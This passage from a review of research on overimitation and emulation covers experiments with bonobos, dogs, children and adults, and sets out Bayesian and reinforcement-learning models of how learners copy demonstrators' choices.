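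After three demonstrations, each learner received a box that looked the same but could not be opened, which gave them a reason to try the gestures once ordinary methods had failed. None of the 46 bonobos, which lived at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo, copied any gesture. They pounded, bit, kicked and shook the box, and ten of them handed it back to the experimenter. Among children aged three to five, 42 of 53 copied at least one gesture, and 15 of those 42 copied both. Nineteen children saw the box opened without the gestures, and none of them made the gestures.

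None of the 46 bonobos overimitated, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. The demonstrator stayed in the room with the children, which may have led them to copy more than they would have alone, but she stayed with the bonobos too.

The bonobos' behaviour agrees with what chimpanzees did with the clear box. It tells us less about the opaque box, because an ape might ignore a wrist rotation in the air, which obviously has no effect on a wooden box, and still copy pushing a rod into a hidden compartment, which could plausibly do something out of sight.

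Clay and Tennie also report that in 2010 Nielsen and Susianto found no overimitation in captive orangutans. The great apes tested so far therefore tend to leave out steps they can see are useless.

### Dogs

Dogs are more willing than apes to copy useless steps, although they usually copy inexactly. Johnston, Holden and Santos (2017), in *Exploring the evolutionary origins of overimitation*, gave dogs and dingoes a puzzle box with a lever that did nothing. A person used the lever and then opened the box. Huber, Popovová and colleagues (2018) report in *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* that 75 per cent of the dogs and 54 per cent of the dingoes performed both actions on their first try.

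Yale Scientific reports that over four tries the animals used the lever less and opened the box more often. Johnston, Holden and Santos took this as clear evidence against overimitation. Huber and colleagues disagree, because about half the animals were still using the lever at the end. The dispute is partly about whether overimitation has to persist after the learner has had a chance to discover that the step is useless. The first-try figures are also hard to interpret, because a lever on a puzzle box may interest a dog even without a demonstration.

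Huber and colleagues therefore separated the useless action from the food. They asked dog owners to get on their hands and knees and touch two coloured dots on a wall with their noses. The owners then moved to a small sliding door 130 centimetres away, pushed it open with their noses and took out a piece of sausage. Of the 60 dogs, 30 saw both actions in either order, 15 saw only the dots and 15 saw only the door.

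Of the 45 dogs that saw their owner touch the dots, 22 touched at least one, compared with two of the 15 that saw only the door. Only eleven dogs touched both dots, and only three of those touched them in the order they had seen. Huber and colleagues accept that stimulus or local enhancement is enough to explain what most of the dogs did. Tennie and colleagues' objection about sticks also applies here, since a dog that investigates a spot its owner has just touched will often touch it with its nose.

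The dogs probably did not believe that the dots released the food. Eight of the 15 dogs that saw only the dots touched at least one, about the same proportion as among dogs that also saw the owner open the door. *Watched or not*, a later study of overimitation in dogs, notes that dogs have often copied the useless action after getting the food.

Dogs copied the useless actions less often when Huber's group repeated the experiment with a stranger in place of the owner. Only eight of 45 dogs touched a dot and none touched both, although the dogs opened the door about as often as before. This suggests that dogs copy useless actions partly because of their relationship with the person. However, Huber, Kubala and Cimarelli (2022), in *Overimitation in Dogs*, found no significant overall link between overimitation and the quality of a dog's relationship with its owner. Mackie and Huber (2023),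 in *Socially priming dogs in an overimitation task*, tried to strengthen the dogs' attachment motives just before the test, but this had no significant main effect on copying.

Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, tested whether dogs copy because they misunderstand the task. Owners showed their dogs two actions, stepping on a box, which did nothing, and opening a bucket, which gave access to a ball. Some of the 81 dogs had a chance to learn what each action did before the demonstration. These dogs still copied the useless action, whereas Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees mostly ignored the top hole of the opaque box once they had experience with the clear one.

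## Why people copy steps that visibly do nothing

People who copy a useless step may believe that it works, or may know that it does nothing and copy it for another reason. Psychologists have proposed both kinds of explanation for this behavior, called overimitation. The explanations predict that the copying will stop under different conditions, so experimenters can test them against each other.

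### Four explanations

Suppose a child watches an adult tap a clear box with a stick, open its door and take out a toy. The child then taps the box too. In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) proposed that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object as evidence of how the object works. They called this automatic causal encoding. If they are right, the child taps because she believes it helps to open the box, so she should keep tapping when nobody is watching, when she is in a hurry and even when told to skip unnecessary steps.

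Whiten, Horner and Marshall-Pescini had proposed a looser version in 2005, known as "copy all, refine later". Most deliberate actions have some purpose, so the child copies the whole sequence without working out what each step does. She later drops any step she finds she can do without. If so, children should copy unnecessary steps most on the first attempt and less with practice.

The other two explanations are social. The child may tap because she wants to be like the adult or to share the activity, which psychologists call affiliation. If so, whether she copies the tapping should depend on who the adult is and whether the adult is there to see it. Or the child may think tapping is a rule of the activity, like rolling a die before moving in a board game. As Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out, a child who believes this will assume that everyone ought to tap and that leaving it out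 is a mistake.

### Training children to spot silly steps

Lyons, Young and Keil first trained 63 children aged three to five to identify unnecessary steps, using eight familiar, transparent containers. In one case the experimenter tapped a plastic jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid and took out a toy dinosaur. He then asked which of these things he "had to do". He praised children who said that the feather was unnecessary and corrected those who did not.

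Next he brought in an unfamiliar object, again largely transparent, and took a toy turtle out of it using both useful and useless actions. He told the child to get the turtle out "however you want" and left the room. Each child received two of three such objects, called the Puzzle Box, the Cage and the Dome. A baseline group of 62 children had the same training but did not see anyone open the objects. Few performed the useless actions, so children of this age could work out how to open the objects for themselves.

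The odds of performing the useless actions were higher among children who had watched the experimenter than among those who had not, by a factor of 147.0 for the Puzzle Box, 21.9 for the Cage and 5.1 for the Dome. Children who had done best in the training copied as much as the rest.

A covert follow-up tested whether the children copied only because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. The experimenter told each child the study was over and gave them a prize. He then pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back for the next participant, and asked the child to check while he rushed to get ready. Copying did not fall significantly on the Cage or the Dome. It fell on the Puzzle Box but was still four times as common as in the baseline group.

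The reported figures imply a large drop on the Puzzle Box, from more than nine children in ten to roughly half. Some children may have forgotten the steps because they had handled other objects in between. Others may have been copying for the experimenter's benefit. *‘Over-imitation’* (2019), a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, describes a conflicting result from McGuigan and Robertson. Most children in that study copied useless steps during the experiment but switched to the efficient method once the experimenter said the experiment was over.

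Lyons and colleagues also gave 29 new children the training and then a direct warning. The experimenter said that he might do something "silly and extra, just like the feather", and told the children to do only what they had to. They copied about as often as the children in the first experiment, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, each child received only one of two objects, and about 15 children per object is too few to detect a moderate drop.

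The same 29 children also took a test designed to stop the copying. The experimenter performed a useless action on one half of an object called the Igloo, then got the turtle out of the other half. Some children saw the halves joined by a connector, and others saw them apart. The odds of copying were 5.3 times as high when the halves were joined. When they were apart, children performed the useless action no more than a baseline group did. The researchers argue that children who copied just to be sociable would have copied in both cases, so the difference suggests that they copied because the step seemed to work. This is their best evidence that beliefs about the mechanism matter, but with so few children the difference was only just significant.

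### Copying what happened to the object

The children performed the useless steps the same way as the experimenter between 75 and 94 per cent of the time, but they improved on the experimenter's method when it was clumsy. On the Cage, the useless step was to turn a metal basket half a circle. Some children saw the experimenter do this with a handle on top, close to the axis, which made it needlessly hard. Of those who went on to turn the basket, 56 per cent used a better-placed handle on the side and another 22 per cent gripped the wire mesh further out.

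These children made the basket turn, as the experimenter had, but used their own methods. They copied the change to the object, so some of what psychologists call overimitation is closer to emulating an unnecessary result.

Lyons and colleagues argue that the easier grips support their explanation, because children who cared about efficiency would have been unlikely to turn the basket unless they thought it necessary. But a child who thought that turning the basket was a rule could also have chosen the easier grip, just as a player who must roll a die can use whichever hand is easier.

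Many studies cannot detect this difference. In *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, Marin, Richert and Fong (2026) point out that researchers typically record only whether a child performed a step. A child who taps a box once with a whole hand gets the same score as one who copies the demonstrator's three taps and grip. Many scoring schemes also ignore the order of the steps.

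### Copying a step while calling it silly

If children copy useless steps because they misunderstand the object, they should not copy steps they recognise as pointless. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) tested this with 94 children aged five to eight and simple objects such as boxes, blocks and a paper fan. In one demonstration, an adult unclipped a box, tapped the top twice with a finger and took out a toy duck. The experimenter then asked the child to get the duck out as quickly as possible. Over five such tasks, 62 per cent of the children copied at least one useless step.

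Afterwards the children rated each step on a five-point scale from sensible to silly. They rated the useless steps as sillier than the necessary ones, and the gap was wider for steps they had copied than for steps they had left out. This second difference was only just significant, and copying a step might itself have changed how a child rated it. Still, many children copied steps they did not think were sensible.

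Children who watched the adult in person copied an average of 2.9 of the five useless steps, compared with 1.2 for those who watched a video. Marsh and colleagues attribute the difference to the adult's presence, since a belief about how a box works should not depend on whether the demonstrator is in the room. They also suggest that mistaken beliefs about the box may matter more for younger children, such as those Lyons and colleagues tested.

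Children's own explanations also count against automatic causal encoding. In 2011, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson asked five-year-olds whether they would perform a useless action they had just seen, and why. According to Marsh and colleagues, only 10 per cent said it helped to get the reward, and the rest could not say why they would do it. Hoehl and colleagues note that the same children could explain the necessary action well. The simplest reading is that most of them did not think the useless action helped, though they may have believed it did without being able to say so.

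The evidence that children treat useless steps as rules comes mainly from experiments with puppets. In studies by Kenward and by Keupp and colleagues, children who had seen a demonstration often protested when a puppet left out the useless step, sometimes even after the puppet had succeeded. Children who thought the step was mechanically necessary would have no reason to object once the puppet had succeeded without it, and those who only wanted to be like the adult would have little reason to correct someone else. The children objected more when the adult had presented the steps as a convention, and some called the puppet's way incorrect.

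In another study from 2011, Lyons and colleagues had children race an orangutan puppet for a reward, and the children repeatedly lost because they kept using the inefficient method. This persistence seems to support automatic causal encoding, but Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought the rules applied to both players. Children can also drop a useless step when they have a reason to. Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that children copied less when the step made the experimenter lose something valuable.

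The evidence for affiliation is weaker because children who copy to affiliate often behave the same way as children who think they are following a rule. In a study by Nielsen and Blank, children watched one adult open a container with useless steps and another open it without them. One adult then left, and the other handed the container to the child. Children tended to use the method of whichever adult stayed. They had seen the container opened without the useless steps, so it is unlikely that they copied those steps because they thought they were needed. But they may have wanted to please the adult who stayed, or thought that they were now playing by her rules.

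### A stranger at the zoo

Laboratory experiments may encourage copying because participants know that someone is interested in what they do. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, placed a transparent puzzle box like Horner and Whiten's among the games for visitors at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a woman posing as another visitor performed the useless steps at the top of the box, pulling or pushing out the bolt and poking a rod into the hole. Then she took a note out through the front, laughed as she read it, put everything back and moved on.

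Of the 100 people who saw this and then got the note out themselves, 84 copied some or all of the useless sequence. Of the 121 visitors who got the note out without seeing a demonstration, only 18 did any of it. The 35 adults who had seen the demonstration copied about as much as the children. Of the 84 who removed the bolt, 78 did it the way the woman had. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the visitors said they had realised they were in an experiment.

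The researchers did not assign visitors to the groups at random. Some visitors reached the box before the woman could begin, and the researchers counted them in the comparison group, which may therefore have included more people who liked to explore for themselves. This is unlikely to account for a gap between 84 and 15 per cent.

The result is hard to explain by affiliation, because the woman had not spoken to the visitors and was out of sight by the time they tried the box. Whiten and colleagues therefore favour "copy all, refine later". They also think it unlikely that visitors believed they were following a rule, because one stranger acting once gives little evidence of a convention. But visitors might reasonably assume that an interactive exhibit has a proper way to be used, and the researchers did not ask them why they had copied. If copying were strictly automatic, it would also be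 hard to explain why 16 people left out all the useless steps.

### When an odd method has an excuse

Infants consider why someone does something unusual when they decide whether to copy it. In 2002 Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a light by touching it with her head. Infants copied the head touch more often when her hands were free than when she was holding something. Gergely's group called this rational imitation. An adult who used her head when her hands were free may have had a reason worth learning, but having full hands is a reason that does not apply to an infant whose hands are free.

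In a version of the test that Buttelmann and colleagues published in 2007, chimpanzees raised by humans also copied an unusual action more often when the demonstrator had chosen it freely than when he'd had no alternative. Chimpanzees that ignore a useless step when the box is clear may therefore still copy an odd method that works. However, their human upbringing may have influenced how the chimpanzees in this study responded to people.

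A head touch does turn on the light, so copying it is inefficient but not overimitation in the strict sense. But the experiment shows that even infants do not copy every deliberate action equally. In a later study, Király, Csibra and Gergely found that 14-month-olds copied the head touch more often when the adult addressed them directly than when they merely happened to see it, although the adult's distance from them also differed between the two conditions.

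Gellén and Buttelmann gave the same task to children between 14 and 36 months old and found that this selectiveness disappeared during the second year. Older children copied the odd method whether or not the adult had been forced to use it, and they often looked at her while copying. Hoehl and colleagues report that Gellén and Buttelmann interpret the looks as a sign of affiliation.

### How evidence and teaching change what children copy

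Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children’s Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, worked out how much of a demonstration a learner ought to copy, given what she has seen. Suppose an adult knocks on a toy, rolls it and squeezes it, and the toy plays music. Call these actions A, B and C. The cause could be the whole sequence ABC, the last two actions BC, or C alone. A hypothesis in their model is a set of sequences that each produce the music. The learner updates her belief in each hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d* by Bayes' rule:

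p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Here p(h) is how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, and p(d | h) is 1 if the hypothesis fits what happened and 0 otherwise. The learner then picks an action sequence with probability proportional to how likely it is to be one of the causes.

Suppose the adult then replaces A with a different action, D, and the music plays again. There are four candidate causes, ABC, DBC, BC and C, which form 16 possible sets, and 13 fit both demonstrations. If all the sets were equally plausible beforehand, BC and C would each have a probability of just under 0.3, and ABC and DBC 0.21 each. The learner should lean towards a shorter sequence, even though she has never seen it on its own. If the music had not played after DBC, that would have ruled out DBC, BC and C, and she should copy ABC in full.

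Children probably do not start with all the sets equally plausible. The model gives each sequence of *L* actions a starting probability of

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p) × e^(−β(L − 2)))

A low value of *p* means the learner expects few ways of producing the music. A high value of β means she expects adults not to waste effort, so longer sequences are more likely to be causes. The values that best matched children's behaviour were *p* = 0.1 and β = 1.4. With these values, a three-action sequence has a 31 per cent starting probability of being a cause, compared with 10 per cent for two actions and 3 per cent for one. After a single successful demonstration of ABC, a learner with these expectations would copy all three actions about 74 per cent of the time. Most earlier experiments on overimitation had shown children only one way of getting the reward, so the model would predict frequent copying.

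Buchsbaum and colleagues tested the model with 81 preschool children. An adult said she did not know how the toy worked, then tried five sequences of three actions while the researchers secretly controlled when the music played. Another 27 children saw the second pattern from an adult who said she knew how the toy worked and would show them. Each row of the table describes 27 children.

| What the child saw | Copied three actions | BC only | C only | Something else |
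|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ABC worked | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Sequences ending in BC worked | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Every sequence worked | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Sequences ending in BC worked, shown by a teacher | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Children shortened the sequence when the evidence suggested they could, but none used the BC shortcut when a teacher gave the same evidence. In the model's explanation, a helpful teacher chooses demonstrations that will lead the learner to the right answer. If BC were enough, she would have shown BC alone, so the first action probably matters.

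Teaching had less effect on full copying, which rose only from 10 children to 14. Nearly half of the taught children did something else, such as trying a new combination. The model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with the first results and 0.99 with the second, but the second correlation is based on only a few proportions.

The model shows that copying an unnecessary step can be a sensible response to limited evidence. It is less useful for explaining overimitation of visibly useless steps, because these children could not see how the toy worked. It also does not explain why a child would copy a step she calls silly.

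### How well the explanations fit

Hoehl and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers all the findings. Nielsen, Kapitány and Elkins found that children copy useless actions an adult performs after she already has the reward, which mistaken beliefs about mechanisms cannot explain. Children who are by themselves also copy actions on the box much more than actions that never touch it, so social motives alone are not enough either. Knowing a shorter method also matters. In a 2018 study by Schleihauf and colleagues, children who first saw the efficient method performed no useless steps. When a second adult then demonstrated some, the children performed them no more than children who had seen no demonstration.

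Using the same tool for the useless and useful steps may add to the confusion. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* notes that children copied less in a study where the two steps needed different tools. If one rod does both jobs, its success at the front of a box may make the earlier poke seem useful too.

"Copy all, refine later" correctly predicts that useless steps become less common with practice, but the decline can be small. In *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information*, children and adults performed 46 per cent of the unnecessary actions on their first attempt at a puzzle box, 40 per cent on their second and 38 per cent on their third. Few studies have given people more than a couple of attempts, and people may drop more of the useless steps over weeks of ordinary use.

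Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, tried to combine the explanations. They propose that children copy a step without much thought if it looks as though it could work, and weigh social reasons only when a step is obviously unconnected to the reward or when they discover a shorter method. To test this, the researchers had five-year-olds watch one adult tear up another person's picture and a second adult comfort the victim. Either the unkind adult or the kind one then used four useless steps to get a marble out of a clear box. As predicted, children's rates of copying the two adults did not differ significantly.

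The other adult then showed the direct method. Schleihauf and Hoehl expected children to be more likely to keep copying the useless steps if the kind adult had shown them, but copying fell by a similar amount in both groups. Copying stayed above the baseline only after the kind adult's demonstration, which is weak support for their prediction because the two groups did not differ significantly.

The researchers estimated that children copied steps that touched the box 56 per cent of the time and other steps 10 per cent of the time. Part of that gap reflects curiosity, since 14 of 28 children pushed the box's useless lever without any demonstration. A useless button gives clearer evidence of copying, because only three of those 28 children pressed it without a demonstration, compared with 45 of 61 who had just seen an adult press it.

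Overimitation also becomes more common with age, at least with unfamiliar objects. Hoehl and colleagues report that 23-month-old children copied almost none of the useless steps on a clear box, while adults copied nearly all of them. If people copied only because they misunderstood simple mechanisms, adults should copy less than children.

Upbringing seems to affect when children start copying useless steps. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, gave a similar task to Aka hunter-gatherers and neighbouring Ngandu farmers in the Central African Republic. Aka children aged four to seven copied almost no useless steps, while Ngandu children of the same age copied far more. Aka adults, however, copied about as many as Western adults do. Hewlett and colleagues later suggested that the difference may come from how children are cared for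 and how egalitarian their society is.

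## Learning rules for imitation and emulation, and what happens when the setting changes

Explanations of imitation and emulation are hard to compare when they are stated only in words. An equation for what a learner takes from a demonstration gives a definite prediction of what the learner will do next, even in a setting where the demonstrator has never acted.

Most experiments that test such equations use simple computer games. The learner watches a demonstrator choose between options, such as slot machines, and then chooses too. Imitation in these games means repeating the demonstrator's choice, because there is no movement worth copying. The results are therefore better evidence about copying choices than about copying physical technique, such as how someone holds a stick.

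### Imitation as a change in value

Suppose a learner keeps a number for each option, called its value, which represents how good the option seems. A learner that improves by trial and error can update the value of an option *c* after choosing it and receiving a reward *r*:

Q(c) ← Q(c) + α × [r − Q(c)]

Q(c) is the value, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that sets how far the value moves towards the latest reward. An imitator can use almost the same equation, with the demonstrator's choice standing in for a reward. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, call this value shaping:

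Q(d) ← Q(d) + η × [1 − Q(d)]

Here *d* is the option the demonstrator chose, 1 is the value of a win, and η is a separate learning rate for demonstrations. If η is 0.2 and the option's value starts at 0, one demonstration raises it to 0.2 and a second raises it to 0.36. The learner does not need to know why the demonstrator chose the option.

Najar and colleagues compared value shaping with two alternatives. In decision biasing, a demonstration temporarily pushes the learner's choices towards the demonstrated option but doesn't change that option's value. In what they call model-based imitation, the learner infers what the demonstrator prefers and lets that influence its own choices.

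One experiment had 24 adult participants and another had 44. Participants chose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which won points more often. Between their own choices, they sometimes saw which symbol another player picked, but not whether that player won. The other player was really a computer program. A skilled version picked the better symbol 80 per cent of the time, and an unskilled version 20 per cent.

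Value shaping best described the people who watched the skilled player. A demonstration still influenced the second choice people made after seeing it, and decision biasing could not reproduce this. An equation without imitation best described most people who watched the unskilled player. Najar and colleagues also analysed an existing dataset of 302 people, and value shaping again described it best.

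Participants never saw the demonstrator's results, so they must have judged the demonstrator's skill in some other way. Najar and colleagues propose that learners imitate more when the demonstrator picks the option they already think is better, and less when the demonstrator picks a different one. A model with this rule fitted participants' choices better than one with a fixed imitation rate. One drawback of the rule is that a learner with a mistaken belief would come to trust a demonstrator who shared it.

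Emulation offered little advantage in this game because both players always chose between the same two symbols, and the same symbol was better for both. The result therefore shows that people use a simple rule when one is enough. Najar and colleagues suggest that people may infer goals when demonstrations are the only information they have.

### Emulation as inference followed by planning

A goal emulator works out what the demonstrator wants, then looks for its own best way to get it. *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* (Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, 2025) gives equations for both steps in a fishing game. The learner knows how often each boat catches each kind of fish, but not which kind is currently worth money. The demonstrator does know this and always picks the best boat available.

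After each choice, the learner updates its belief that fish *i* is the valuable one by Bayes' rule:

P(i | choice) = P(choice | i) × P(i) / Σⱼ P(choice | j) × P(j)

P(choice | i) is 1 if someone who wanted fish *i* would have made that choice from the boats on offer, and 0 otherwise. The valuable fish can change, so the learner becomes a little less certain before each new trip:

P(i) ← λ × P(i) + (1 − λ) × [1 − P(i)] / 2

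λ is the learner's estimate of the chance that the valuable fish has stayed the same. If it has changed, either of the other two fish is equally likely to have replaced it. To plan, the learner calculates the chance that each boat will catch the valuable fish:

Q(boat) = Σᵢ P(i) × T(i | boat)

T(*i* | boat) is how often that boat catches fish *i*. A standard formula called softmax turns values into choices, whether the values come from imitation or emulation. The probability of choosing an option with value Q is proportional to e^(βQ), so the learner usually picks the option with the highest value, and more reliably when β is large.

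### Three fishing trips

Levy and colleagues designed a short sequence of trips after which an imitator and an emulator should choose different boats. The following example fits their design but uses invented names.

| | Trout | Perch | Pike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat A | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Boat B | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Boat C | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Trout is the valuable fish, but only the demonstrator knows this. On the first trip, boat A is unavailable and the demonstrator picks C over B. On the second trip, C is unavailable and the demonstrator picks A over B. The third trip is the same as the first. The learner must then choose between A and C.

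The imitator in this example raises the value of each boat the demonstrator chooses and lowers the value of the boat the demonstrator passes over. All values start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. The emulator starts with no idea which fish is valuable and uses a λ of 0.8, as Levy and colleagues do in their illustration.

| The demonstrator picks | Emulator's belief in trout / perch / pike | Imitator's value for A / B / C |
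|---|---|---|
| C over B | 0.50 / 0 / 0.50 | 0 / −0.50 / 0.50 |
| A over B | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.50 / −0.75 / 0.50 |
| C over B | 0.89 / 0 / 0.11 | 0.50 / −0.88 / 0.75 |

The imitator has seen the demonstrator choose C twice and A once, so it prefers C, which catches trout only 20 per cent of the time. Changing the learning rate doesn't help, because two demonstrations always raise an option's value more than one demonstration does. A simpler imitator that just repeats the demonstrator's last choice (Levy and colleagues call this one-step imitation) also picks C.

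The emulator considers which boats were available. Choosing C over B rules out perch, because someone who wanted perch would have taken B. Choosing A over B then rules out pike, leaving only trout, because A never catches pike and B sometimes does. After the third trip, a switch to pike is still possible, and allowing for this and one more possible switch before the learner's turn lowers the belief in trout to 0.72. The chance of catching the valuable fish is then about 0.60 with A and 0.29 with C. With β at 5, the emulator picks A about 83 per cent of the time, while the imitator picks C about 78 per cent of the time.

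The two learners watched the same choices and differ only because the demonstrator's best boat was sometimes missing. If the learner always had the same boats as the demonstrator, copying the latest choice would work as well as understanding it, as long as the valuable fish stayed the same.

### What people did in the fishing game

Levy and colleagues recruited 300 people online and analysed data from 226, excluding the others mostly because they failed comprehension checks or chose almost at random. Each person played eight blocks of 17 trips, and every block began with a sequence like the one above. On average, people picked the emulator's boat in 62 per cent of these tests.

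No single rule described the choices best. The best description was a mixture of emulation and one-step imitation:

P(choice) = ω × P(emulation) + (1 − ω) × P(imitation)

The weight ω was about 0.64, so emulation had more influence than imitation. Levy and colleagues think people may mostly emulate but repeat the demonstrator's last choice when their attention lapses or they cannot understand what the demonstrator is doing. The equation describes average behaviour and does not show what anyone was thinking on a particular trip.

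The experiment's main purpose was to test whether people emulate more when more is at stake. In half the blocks, called festival days, the valuable fish earned ten times as much. If inferring a goal takes effort, people should be more willing to make that effort when the reward is larger. But the stakes had no detectable effect on how often people chose the emulator's boat (p = 0.84), and letting ω differ between ordinary and festival days did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

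This is weak evidence against the general idea that people weigh effort against reward. Levy and colleagues point out that participants could see how often each boat caught each fish, so emulation may have taken too little effort for anyone to avoid it. The bonus for the whole game was also at most $3.50, so even a festival day was not worth much.

Before the experiment, Levy and colleagues ran simulations to find out when emulation has an advantage. They varied how often the valuable fish changed and how predictable the boats were, and ran 250 simulations of 150 trips for each combination. The emulator clearly outperformed the imitator that builds up values, but only when the valuable fish changed about every five to ten days. If it changed less often, the imitator had time to learn which boats were best and made the same choices as the emulator. If it changed more often, the demonstrator's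 past choices were out of date for both learners.

Emulation's advantage over one-step imitation was largest when the valuable fish rarely changed, because the one-step imitator retains only the last choice and so cannot benefit from stability. Emulation's advantage over both kinds of imitation also grew when each boat caught the same fish more reliably, because knowing which fish is valuable is of little use if no boat reliably catches it.

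### When people shift from one rule to the other

The fishing game is adapted from an earlier experiment with slot machines. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty tested two groups of 30 people, the second to check the results from the first (*Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, 2019; final version 2020). Each machine paid out green, blue or red tokens, and colours on the machine showed how likely each token was. Only one colour was worth money at any time, and only the demonstrator knew which.

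The researchers changed two features of the game between blocks of 30 trials. The valuable colour switched either once or five times in a block, and each machine's colour probabilities were either 75, 20 and 5 per cent or a more balanced 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Frequent switches should hurt an imitator because they make the demonstrator's choices less consistent. More balanced probabilities should hurt an emulator, who would find it harder to decide what to do even when the goal is clear.

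Charpentier and colleagues proposed that people give each strategy more influence when its predictions are more reliable. Their equation predicted about 75 per cent of choices by people whose data they had not used to fit it. Imitation alone predicted about 71 per cent and emulation alone about 68 per cent. The estimated weight on emulation was highest when the colour switched often and the machines were clear (0.60 in the first group and 0.55 in the second), and lowest when the colour was stable and the machines were mixed (0.47 and 0.43).

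These weights come from an equation that assumes people shift between strategies, so they cannot by themselves show that people do. Fitting each strategy separately gives better evidence. Emulation described people better whenever the machines were clear, and imitation described them better when the machines were mixed and the valuable colour was stable. When the machines were mixed and the colour switched often, neither strategy did better. Both groups showed this pattern.

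The shifts were modest, and people used both strategies throughout. People seem to respond to how well they can make sense of the demonstrator's choices, but Levy and colleagues found no response to how much money was at stake. In an exploratory analysis, a model with one-step imitation described the choices at least as well as one with gradual imitation, which agrees with the results from the fishing game.

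The researchers also scanned participants' brains. In both groups, activity in areas including the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of emulation. Activity linked to the reliability of imitation appeared in the first group but not the second. In *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, Gonzalez and Chang praise the repeat study but question whether equations fitted to such an artificial game will describe how people learn from others in ordinary life, where the learner and the person being observed adapt to each other.

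### New options and new rewards

The fishing boats example covers a demonstrator and learner with different options, but a related problem arises when an option is completely new. Suppose a fourth boat arrives that catches trout 95 per cent of the time. An emulator that has worked out that trout is valuable can choose the new boat straight away. An imitator has no value for the new boat because the demonstrator has never been seen accepting or refusing it.

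Now suppose the boats stay the same but perch becomes the valuable fish after the demonstrator has left. B is then the best boat, followed by A and then C. The imitator's values rank them in the opposite order, so it picks C, which never catches perch. An emulator that hears about the change can use what it knows about the boats to choose B without another demonstration.

However, someone has to tell the emulator that perch are now the fish worth catching. Otherwise it will keep looking for trout, while slowly becoming less certain that trout are worth catching. Emulation separates what is worth having from how to get it, so the learner can replace one piece of knowledge and keep the other, but emulation doesn't provide the replacement.

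### When the demonstrator leaves

Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, used computer simulations to test what learners retain from copying an expert once the expert is gone. The learners moved around a 100-square grid with walls and four special squares, three of which held rewards worth 25, 50 and 75 points. Each round lasted until the learner found a reward or had made 40 moves. An expert that had practised for 120 rounds accompanied the learner for ten rounds, and then the learner continued alone for ten more.

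The researchers compared two ways of copying. A value-shaping learner added a bonus to the value of each move it saw the expert make from a given square. A decision-biasing learner was drawn towards wherever the expert was:

π = (1 − w) × own choice + w × step towards the expert

Here π is the learner's policy, and *w* sets how strongly it follows the expert. Following the expert in this way directly changes where the learner goes, but not its estimate of a square's value. The learner updates that estimate only from the rewards and penalties it receives along the way.

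Each kind of copying had a model-free and a model-based version. The model-free learner kept only a table of how good each move had turned out to be. The model-based learner also built a world model, a record of where each move leads. Between moves, it used this record to rehearse earlier steps and update its values without taking those steps again. None of the learners tried to infer the expert's goals. Two more learners, one model-free and one model-based, learned without watching the expert.

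All the copying learners did better than the solitary ones while the expert was present. When the expert left, the model-free follower's performance fell sharply, to below that of the model-free learner that had never seen an expert, although nothing else about the grid had changed. Keßler and colleagues explain that the follower had mostly visited the squares along the expert's routes, so it had poor value estimates for the rest of the grid and no way to work them out.

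The model-based follower had also spent its early rounds following the expert, but it kept improving and eventually overtook both value-shaping learners. It had recorded where moves lead, so it could plan new routes once it stopped following. The value-shaping learners kept performing well, even without a world model, because the expert's choices were now part of their own values.

Keßler and colleagues then repeated the simulation with a further change after the expert left:

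- When they swapped the values of two of the special squares, most learners did worse at first. All the model-based learners recovered, while the model-free follower collapsed as before.
- When they moved the starting squares one step towards the corners, most of the learners that had copied the expert dipped briefly and recovered. The model-free follower collapsed again.

The model-free follower failed even when the rewards and starting squares stayed the same, so its main problem was coping without the demonstrator. Tuning may also have contributed. The researchers tuned the copying learners to do as well as possible in the ten rounds with the expert, but tuned the solitary ones on all 20 rounds. This favours parameter values that make the copying learners rely heavily on the expert, and a follower tuned for the whole task might have explored more.

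The simulations also do not show how an emulator would have performed, because none of the learners inferred goals. The researchers never moved the walls, so they did not test what happens when a learner's world model is wrong.

### A demonstrator with different tastes

Copying also depends on the learner wanting what the demonstrator wants. Collette, Pauli and colleagues tested this in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (2017), using 43 people and three slot machines that paid out food. Participants first learned the tastes of two demonstrators, one who liked the same foods as they did and one whose tastes differed. They then watched each demonstrator choose between machines but never saw which food came out. When participants chose for themselves, they were playing for food they would have to eat.

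A learner who copies the demonstrator with opposite tastes will keep choosing the machine most likely to give the food the learner likes least. Collette and colleagues say that pure imitation would "fail abjectly" here. People did much better, choosing their own best machine about equally often after watching either demonstrator, although their choices were somewhat worse overall after watching the dissimilar one.

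Avoiding whatever the dissimilar demonstrator chooses would be a cheap solution. Collette and colleagues therefore gave their imitator a way to reverse the values it had learned:

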